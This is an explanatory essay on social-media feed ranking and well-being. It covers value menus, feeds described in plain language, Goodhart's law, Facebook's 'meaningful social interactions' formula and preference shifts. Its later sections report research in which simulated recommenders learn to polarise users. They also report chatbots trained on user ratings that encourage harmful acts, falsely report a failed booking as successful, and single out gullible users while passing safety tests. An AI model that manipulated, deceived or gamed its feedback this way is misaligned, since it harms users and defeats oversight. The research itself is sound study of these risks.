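### A menu of 78 values

Schwartz's list was not designed for feeds and leaves out things people want from them, such as humour and accuracy. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines six lists of values, including one for recommender systems and one from Reddit communities, into one list of 78. Its browser extension lets X users promote or demote any of them. A smaller GPT model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each chosen value, and the extension reorders about 70 posts at a time with the same kind of weighted sum. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's ratings matched those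 of human raters 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present.

Kolluri and colleagues kept only values that a reader could identify in a single post. This excluded diversity of content, for example, which is a property of a whole feed. Much of what makes a life go well can't be identified in a single post either. The extension can promote posts about friendship, but it can't detect whether the user spends time with friends.

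The weights people chose also depended on which other values they were shown. Participants who saw only one of the six lists gave equality an average weight of 0.50 if it was on their list, while those who saw all 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the longer list let people say more precisely what they wanted, for instance by choosing empathy or tolerance instead. That is plausible, but the difference also means that whoever writes the list influences what users appear to value.

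### Describing a feed in words

Users can also describe the feed they want in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Bluesky that turns such a description into a feed. One participant wanted to "avoid outrage-farming content, repetitive posts, and really political takes". A language model converts the description into suggested accounts, search terms and lists of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those lists and removes those that score 0. Bonsai ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, weighted as the user chooses.

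Other people's likes and reposts can therefore still raise a post, but the user's own likes don't train the system. One participant enjoyed being able to like or repost something without worrying about what the feed would show next. Annotators who compared posts with the users' instructions judged 70% of the posts relevant and said 7% should have been excluded. That error rate may be too high for someone avoiding dieting videos, though it is tolerable for someone avoiding football.

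People often leave out something essential when they describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the "articulation gap". One of their participants asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed mostly about soccer. The researchers address this by having a language model interview users about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, and then qualities such as tone. When the model asked this participant which leagues to cover, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

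In their experiment, 400 people first described a feed unaided. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with instructions that covered the same points. Everyone then compared their two feeds. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview and 29% preferred their first one. The written instructions made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. Interviewed people liked 56% of the posts in their interview feeds and 50% of those in their first feeds, about one extra post in a feed of 20.

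More detail sometimes made a feed worse. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive, and one who had asked for Star Wars got less of it because the added preferences diluted the main one. People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings than the other group did to posts chosen using their first description. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made participants more exacting.

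The interview also shapes the wishes it records, because participants often adopted the model's suggestions and sometimes pasted them in as answers. An informed-desire theorist might welcome this when a suggestion reminds people of something they care about. It is more worrying when people accept a suggestion to avoid thinking of their own answer.

Written descriptions also take more computation to use than a fixed list of values. A platform can label a post once for 19 values and reuse the labels for every user, but it has to compare the post separately with each user's description. Popowski and colleagues' system took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed.

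### What the studies measured

| System | Participants | Time spent | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire or sliders | 141 and 250 | One session | Whether people recognised their feed; effort (sliders only) |
| Alexandria | 12 and 257 | An interview of 30–45 minutes; about ten minutes of use | Opinions of the tool; which values people chose |
| Bonsai | 15 | A median of 11 days | Interviews, usage logs, relevance of posts |
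| Feed elicitation | 400 | About 40 minutes | Preferred feed, ratings of posts, effort |

None of these studies measured well-being. Only the Bonsai study lasted longer than a single session, and all but one of its participants were academics. Popowski and colleagues suggest that feeds with a purpose could improve people's mental health, but they say a longer study would be needed to establish this.

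Favourable comments from users are weak evidence even that a feed is better. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a system when it had controls, even though those controls had random effects. The people interviewed about Alexandria and Bonsai knew that they had chosen the settings, so they may have partly liked the feeling of control. Unlabelled comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it, because participants in the elicitation study may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on.

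### Whether stated wishes are a good guide

Ranking by stated values and described wishes makes the user's own view the standard, which answers much of the charge of paternalism. It also gives the platform a score for every post, which measures of life satisfaction can't provide. But the score only reflects what the user thinks is worth seeing, which may not be what makes their life better.

People's values in life only roughly predict which posts they want to see. Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.39 on average. In a separate set of interviews, one person who cared about nature turned the nature slider down because people on Twitter "amplify the worst part" of such topics. Another turned the achievement slider up to see more posts about AI. A platform should therefore ask people what they want in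 their feed instead of inferring it from their values.

Even when people ask for something directly, they can be mistaken about what is good for them. Someone who values security might ask for news about local crime and become more afraid to go out. Others might use the controls to avoid everything that challenges them. One Bonsai participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. The researchers behind the value sliders suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is typical across the population. This would stop people from shutting out opposing values completely, but it would also override some of their wishes.

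### Who would make the effort

Few people use platforms' existing controls beyond following accounts, and this isn't always because they don't care. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports that many YouTube users didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. The button also works only after an unwanted video has appeared, whereas a written instruction can keep the video out from the start. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) commonly used "Not interested", but some found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) notes that people may also sense something is wrong with their feed without knowing what to change.

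Language models make it easier to start building a feed. A Bonsai user with experience of other feed-building tools said that a feed that took five minutes would previously have taken hours. But only four of the 15 participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made minimal edits, and six abandoned or replaced their first feed. All had volunteered for the study and received $50, so ordinary users would probably do less.

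Most people would therefore get whatever default the platform chose. The platform could base the default on the average settings of users who do express a preference, but Alexandria's results suggest that this would capture little of what individuals want. Among the 44 people who saw the full menu, only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight distinguishable from zero. A feed based on those averages would contain more cheerful and useful posts and less spam, but it would largely ignore the values that some people wanted more of and others wanted less.

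## How a proxy fails when it is optimised

Predicted survey answers, surrogate indexes and value labels are all proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what a platform cares about. A proxy can track satisfaction well across all videos but poorly among the few that a feed shows, because ranking selects the videos with the highest scores, and a high score is partly a sign that the proxy overestimates satisfaction. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

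Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example from a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors | The top-scoring video owes much of its score to error |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Twenty comments often mean that a friend has news, while 16,000 often mean a fight |
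| Causal | The platform raises the proxy without affecting the goal | An app prompts people to bookmark videos, so bookmarks rise but the videos are no better |
| Adversarial | People with other goals respond to the proxy | Page owners copy posts that have already drawn a lot of engagement |

The last example is a real case from Facebook, which found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their main tactic was to copy and repost content with high engagement rates.

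Causal failures can also arise inside a trained model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a model that scores a language model's answers could learn to reward length if informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by those scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a recommender that learned that good repair films tend to be long could favour padded ones.

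The variants often occur together but need different remedies. Better statistics can reduce error in a score, but they won't stop a page owner in Macedonia from copying posts.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be an item's value to the user and M its proxy score, both in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the average value rises in a straight line with the score) and their correlation is ρ, then

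expected G, given M = ρ × M

The highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average 3.24 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, which one platform reported for its predicted survey answers, the top item is worth

0.2 × 3.24 = 0.65 SD

A perfect measure would have found an item worth 3.24 SD. The weak measure is still useful, since the item it picked, at 0.65 SD, is better than about 74% of the others. But searching more items adds little. The top-scoring item out of a million would be worth about 0.97 SD, whereas doubling the measure's correlation to 0.4 would raise the top-scoring item out of a thousand to 1.30 SD.

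The correlation of 0.2 also understates how well the predictions track what people think, because single survey answers are noisy. If their reliability is 0.5, the correlation with the underlying attitude is 0.2/√0.5 = 0.28, and the top item is worth 0.92 SD. This corrects for random noise but not for systematic errors, such as people praising documentaries because they think they ought to like them.

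*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. This means pulling each score towards the average according to how unreliable it is. Pulling every score by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged, so the platform's expectations are corrected but its choices stay the same. The correction helps the platform choose better when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a new video scores 4 points above average on very little data and should keep a tenth of its lead, while an established one scores 2 points above average and should keep half. Their corrected leads are 0.4 and 1, so the established video moves ahead.

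### When a few errors are very large

Even when errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 between score and value means that only about 4% of the top item's lead in score comes from its value. But that share stays the same however hard the platform selects, so items with higher scores are still better on average. This stops being true if the errors have heavier tails than the value, meaning that very large errors are more common than very large differences in value.

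Suppose a proxy measures value exactly for 999 videos in every 1,000. The remaining one has a misleading thumbnail, which adds 10 SD to its score. Videos with misleading thumbnails vary in value as much as the others do, and on average they are neither better nor worse. Across all videos, proxy and value correlate at 0.95, which would delight most engineers. Here is the average value of the top-scoring video, compared with a proxy that has the same correlation and bell-curve errors:

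| Videos to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 SD | 1.5 SD |
| 100 | 2.4 SD | 2.3 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.1 SD | 1.4 SD |

Among 1,000 videos, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a misleading thumbnail, in which case a video with a misleading thumbnail ranks first. If such videos were worse than average, the top pick would be worth even less.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how a proxy score relates to true value under several kinds of error. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring items falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If value has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential curve, value eventually levels off as scores rise, and further selection neither helps nor harms. With the same limit and power-law errors,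 which make extreme errors much more common, value rises with the score, peaks and then falls back to the average as scores keep rising.

This happens because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose an item needs a score of 11 to get into the feed, and errors large enough to get it there are on average 50% larger than necessary. A good item worth 1 needs an error of at least 10, so if it gets in, its error averages 15 and its score 16. A bad item worth 0 needs an error of at least 11, so if it gets in, its score averages 16.5. Few bad items get in, but those that do score higher on average than the good ones.

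For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. X's feed shows roughly the top 1% of its candidates, and by this rule, selecting that few safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Nobody knows whether the errors in real feeds follow a power law, so the rule can't be applied directly. But it shows that a high correlation across all items isn't enough to make a proxy safe.

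El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a toy recommender with a user whose answers drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender by testing them on a model of the user whose answers drift less than the user's do. Measured and actual satisfaction correlate at 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score (61,099) has an actual score of 986, while another version would have scored 56,539. They say this isn't compelling evidence about real systems, and they chose the size of the modelling error themselves.

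### Leaving out something people value

A measure without any error can also fail if it covers only some of what people value. Suppose a user cares about enjoyment from an app, E, and time with friends, F, and their life is worth E + F. Time and attention are limited, so E² + F² can't exceed 100. The platform measures only enjoyment and keeps increasing it:

| Stage | Enjoyment | Time with friends | Total |
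|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| Best balance | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| More optimisation | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| Maximum enjoyment | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

The user loses little more than one unit of time with friends while gaining the first three units of enjoyment, but more than four while gaining the last unit. A team that stopped checking after the early gains would think its measure worked.

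Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the same kind of limit in an example with four goods: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two goods the system optimises, the total eventually falls below its starting point. They then prove a general result. If a system keeps maximising a fixed score that leaves out at least one good, it will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

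- People always prefer more of each good, and all the goods draw on limited resources.
- Moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact.)
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.
- The system optimises all the way.

In the two-good example, the total stops falling at 10 because time with friends can't go below zero. An omitted good such as mental health may have much further to fall.

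The last assumption is the least realistic for a feed. Companies change their formulas, people put their phones down, and the effects of leaving Facebook were about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some goods also rise together at first, as when a friend's post is enjoyable and revives a friendship. So the theorem is a reason to expect gains to run out and reverse, but it can't be used to predict when. It also means that scores on a questionnaire about happiness, relationships and meaning aren't safe to maximise indefinitely if the questionnaire leaves out sleep.

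### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", or MSI (Fortune, 2018). He gave the well-being research described earlier as the reason, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared that users would eventually leave.

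A team had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many posts of their own people would go on to write. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting. The team settled on these:

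| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (30 according to Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. It then multiplied the points for an interaction by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If a stranger commented "You people make me sick", the comment would therefore earn 9 points (30 × 0.3). A like from a friend would earn 1, assuming that Facebook counted friends' interactions in full.

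The change did much of what the company wanted. The decline in comments slowed, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse, and the holdout survey described earlier found no effect on well-being.

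That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In November, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

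Political parties in several countries made similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team blamed the change in ranking for making its posts more negative. The team estimated that 80% of them were negative, up from half. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Other internal memos described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. An outside report from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

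The evidence that MSI made publishers and parties angrier is suggestive but not conclusive. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had an interest in blaming the algorithm. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and a party that had become more negative might also want to blame the algorithm. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. The correlation between negative comments and clicks doesn't show what publishers would have posted under the old ranking. Still, people with different interests in several countries described the same incentive, and the point system did create it.

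Facebook corrected the formula slowly. In spring 2020 it reduced the weight on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, wrote that Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI ("meaningful social interactions") score as a means to well-being, but a drop in that score was now a reason to reject a fix for harmful content. Around October 2020, Facebook cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero.

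In August 2021 Facebook began testing less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and it applied the change worldwide in July 2022, according to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021). Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as removing "all weight" given to these two predictions for political posts. People in the tests said they saw less content they didn't value. In 2023 Facebook was giving more weight to survey-based signals, and in January 2025 Meta announced another change in its approach to politics.

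Facebook had earlier tried a blunter remedy, demoting political content more heavily, and it worked badly. Views of publishers the company considered high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose, according to Social Media Today. Heavy demotion had a "high and inefficient cost", according to an internal analysis reported by The Washington Times (2023).

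The announced goal was well-being, but the formula included no measure of it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using comments as a proxy for well-being than against trying to measure well-being itself.

### How people could game a flourishing score

Most known cases of gaming involve engagement, so any account of how creators would game a flourishing score is inference. They would probably learn to sound wholesome. If a language model rates posts for how caring they are, a creator could raise the rating of the gossip clip from the earlier examples by adding the caption "Be kind to yourself today", without changing the clip itself. Creators could also film staged acts of charity, or end every video by thanking viewers for growing with them.

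Surveys are harder for creators to game, because creators can't choose who gets the question. But on Kuaishou, fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. A new video with 50,000 views would have at most about five answers, so its rank would depend mostly on a model's prediction from the video's features and people's behaviour. Creators can copy the features of videos that satisfied people, such as a gentle voice or a sunrise, and once enough of them do, those features no longer predict satisfaction.

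A platform could inflate its own survey score, even unintentionally, by changing when it asks the question. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people were in a worse mood around the election than in December, so a company could have reported a gain by moving its annual survey from November to December. A team that wanted more responses might also show the question right after videos that users had shared. If people are more likely to answer when they are pleased, the response rate and the satisfaction score would both rise, and the team would have no reason to suspect a problem.

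The wording of a survey question can similarly raise the score. A user can answer yes to "Did you find something worthwhile today?" if only one item in a hundred was good, so that question will get more favourable answers than "Was your time here well spent?" A manager whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to prefer the first question.

The recommender could also learn to game the score. Suppose the app asks users to rate the whole session after every fiftieth item, and the system trains on the answers. It may find by trial and error that people give higher ratings if item 49 praises them or shows a friend saying something warm about them. It could then fill the other 49 places with whatever holds attention. The system could learn this without any intention to deceive, if a flattering item happened to come before the question in enough sessions. Asking at random times would prevent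 this, but the system could still change what users want until they are easier to satisfy.

### Defences and their limits

Combining measures helps when their errors are independent. If a platform averages two proxies that each correlate with value at 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.28, and the expected value of the top-scoring item out of 1,000 rises from 0.65 to 0.90 SD above the mean. With five such proxies, it would be 1.35 SD. But if the wholesome caption inflates all five scores in the same way, the average is no better than any one of them. Proxies of different kinds, such as survey answers, ratings by paid reviewers and whether people return to an author, are less likely to share an error. Requiring an item to pass a minimum on each measure also prevents a very high score on one from offsetting a very low score on another.

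A platform can also limit how hard it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several AI papers that discuss this idea. One way is to show a random item from the top 10% instead of the top item. In the example with misleading thumbnails, this raises the average value from 1.4 to 1.7 SD, because only about one in a hundred of the items in the top 10% has a misleading thumbnail. With bell-curve errors, it lowers the average value from 3.1 to 1.7 SD, so a platform with errors of this kind loses much of the value for protection it doesn't need.

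Capping an individual signal is a relatively easy way to limit the damage it can do, though it doesn't make the signal more accurate. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook set no upper limit on a post's points, so a penalty hardly affected the rank of posts with extremely high scores. It had also weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, and it capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Caps can also weaken organised campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues say that people report and block posts strategically to push them down for everyone else, and that some platforms cap or normalise these signals in response.

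Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for omitted goods. The first is to require the system to leave everything outside the score unchanged. In the two-good example this would block all progress, because extra enjoyment always takes time from friends. A looser version is practical, in which a company could refuse to launch any ranking that, in a holdout, reduces sleep or time with friends by more than a set amount. The second remedy is to keep changing the score so that it contains the goods that currently matter most. In the example, designers would switch from enjoyment to time with friends once enjoyment passed 7.07.

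Frequent updates to the proxy are guaranteed to help only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. The designers also have to know what users currently value most, which the platform had trouble measuring in the first place. Facebook took more than two and a half years to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, although its researchers had been warning about outrage since 2018.

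Fresh surveys shorten that delay, as long as the platform asks about the items it ranks highest now. Old answers describe the feed as it was before creators adapted to it. A small sample can reveal a common problem. If 5% of top-ranked videos are frauds, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same checks would almost certainly miss a problem that affects one video in 10,000, such as a scam aimed at a few lonely people.

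Measures that stay out of training provide an independent check, because the model cannot learn their quirks. They lose some of that independence when managers use them to choose between designs. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, and measures well-being with a standard error of 0.01 SD each time. The best of the 100 will appear to improve well-being by about 0.025 SD. If the company launches that change, it has optimised for noise. Testing the change again on new users would expose this mistake but not a biased survey question, because the second test would have the same bias.

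Keeping the held-out questions secret would make them harder to game, but it would also stop outsiders from judging whether they are any good. A platform could let independent researchers choose the questions and publish them after each round, with new wording for the next. The new wording would make results harder to compare from year to year, but a new feed could still be compared with a holdout group, because both groups would answer the same questions at the same time.

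## When the recommender changes the user

A recommender can satisfy users by finding items that suit their tastes or by making their tastes easier to suit. A preference shift occurs when recommendations change what a user wants. Better surveys don't solve this problem, because people whose tastes have shifted are telling the truth when they say they are satisfied. In a comparison with a holdout, the shift would look like a success.

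### How a shift pays for itself

Suppose a feed shows someone one item at a time and can choose between calm content and outrage. Each calm item gives the user 0.6. The first outrage item gives only 0.3, but it changes their taste, and every outrage item after that gives 0.9. Over ten steps, the totals are

calm throughout: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

outrage throughout: 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4

Each outrage item is worth 0.3 by the user's original taste, so the second path is worth 3.0, half as much as staying calm.

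Which path a recommender takes depends on how far ahead it looks. If it maximises only the next score, it chooses calm content, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. Over two steps the paths tie at 1.2, and from three steps on, outrage wins. In general, if a calm item yields b, the first outrage item a, and later ones c, shifting the user pays over more than

(c − a) / (c − b) steps

Even if the first outrage item were upsetting enough to score −30, the threshold would be 103 steps, or about a day's viewing for someone who watches 100 videos a day. For a system that discounts future rewards, switching to outrage earns a higher total discounted reward once γ is above 0.5. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier recommenders, one that used a γ of 0.4 and would stay with calm content, and one that used 0.9 and would switch to outrage.

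*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a user who can switch from one taste to another but can't switch back. A system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the switch if the best possible long-run average score is higher after it than without it.

Making the system look only one step ahead is an incomplete solution, because it then keeps choosing clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can also reward the system for changing what people like.

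### What simulated recommenders learned

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a learning algorithm would find by itself the strategy of manipulating people's opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. They call this "user tampering". Their test for it is whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on what people want.

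In one simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, an assumption based on research into real social media users. Greater partisanship raises their chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Showing this user only left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If seven right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% limit, showing those first and then 23 left-wing posts would earn 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks.

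The algorithm learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the other side, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it showed posts that matched the stronger taste it had created. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that matched their existing tastes. A simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, so the gain from tampering was small. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

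Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that whether a recommender rewarded only for the next click is safe depends on the whole training process. They call an incentive "hidden" if changing users would improve the system's results but the system doesn't act on this, for example because it never gets credit for later effects. Adding a second layer of training can make the system start acting on the incentive.

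They tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. A learner trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had better results at selection, so cooperation often spread, even though each learner still trained only on its present reward.

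In a toy news recommender, the same selection process made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, because people who weren't interested in the articles came back less often. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple game but failed in the news recommender.

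Companies may do something similar when they test many versions of a feed and keep those with the best metrics after several months. This process could favour versions that happen to make people's tastes easier to satisfy, even if every version optimises only one step ahead.

All of these results come from simulations that researchers designed so that the recommender could change users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. Kuaishou's system for shortening return times has the long horizon that the theory requires, but its published results cover visits and retention, not changes in users' tastes.

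A platform could test for a shift directly by randomly giving some users a long-horizon recommender and others a one-step recommender for six months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items for a week. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders had changed their tastes or habits in different ways. The platform would still have to find out whether users welcomed the change.

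### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

The evidence from chatbots is more detailed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. (They also say that researchers have already shown such incentives empirically in recommenders, but the two papers they cite for this are the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.)

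Their users were simulated as well, with language models playing people who ask for advice or help. The main chatbot started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rated encouragement highly. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.

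The case closest to a preference shift involved simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but the chatbot needed a horizon of only two replies to learn this behavior.

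In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users were gullible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Years of viewing history could help a recommender identify users who are susceptible to harm, such as someone with an eating disorder. Harm to these users would barely change average well-being. If a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, which most surveys would miss.

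The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

Because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, these experiments can't show how many real people reward bad advice. Anderson and colleagues cite later evidence from real people, a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made users more dependent and less inclined to help others. They also point out that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. This evidence makes it more credible that training on approval can harm users, but it doesn't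 show that a deployed system has learned to single out gullible users.

### The earlier self and the later self

If the user in the ten-step example ends up enjoying outrage, someone has to decide whose opinion of the change counts. The two paths score differently depending on who judges them:

| Who judges | Calm throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each step | 6.0 | 8.4 |
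| The user as they were at the start | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| The user as they are at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on clicks or satisfaction follow the first row, where people judge each moment as they live it. This standard rewarded the recommender for causing the shift, even though it seems like a natural one to use.

Judging by the final self is worse, because it ignores the user's initial dislike entirely. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds it can satisfy her more by soothing her health worries. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

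Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available. The standard example, which gave Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Satisfaction from such an adjustment is weak evidence that the options were good, since the person might have adjusted to other options just as well. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, users adapt in this way by drifting towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, so they come to like outrage if the feed is full of it.

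Judging recommendations by the user's earlier preferences seems safer, because the system can't alter what the user wanted in the past. But a system trained this way will work against users who change their minds. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns their tastes, it will keep recommending conspiracy theories, and will try to win them back if they lose interest.

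Serving the preferences a user started with can make the user miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

A platform can try to keep the standard fixed by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user, instead of for actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would soon be out of date, so someone who developed an interest in politics on their own would still see little political content. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that if the model is built from past clicks, the recommender may still be rewarded for influencing users, because those clicks already reflect how people respond after recommendations have influenced them.

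### A self with full information

A third candidate is the informed self that desire theorists appeal to. This handles many easy cases. If outrage makes people sleep less and they don't know it, an informed version of them might reject it, whatever they say now.

Information doesn't resolve every disagreement between a user's earlier and later preferences, though. A user may dislike outrage before the shift and enjoy it afterwards, while knowing exactly what it is like both times. A platform also can't ask the user's ideal self, so someone has to guess the answer.

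Carroll and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by requiring that every possible self be at least as well off as it would be without the system. In the example, suppose that calm content is worth only 0.1 to the user after the shift, and that without the feed they would read a book, which is worth 0.5 per step to either self. Compared with reading, the original self gains 0.1 from each calm item and loses 0.2 from each outrage item, while the later self loses 0.4 from each calm item and gains 0.4 from each outrage item. The original self needs at least two calm items for every outrage item, and the later self needs at least as much outrage as calm, so only an empty feed is acceptable to both.

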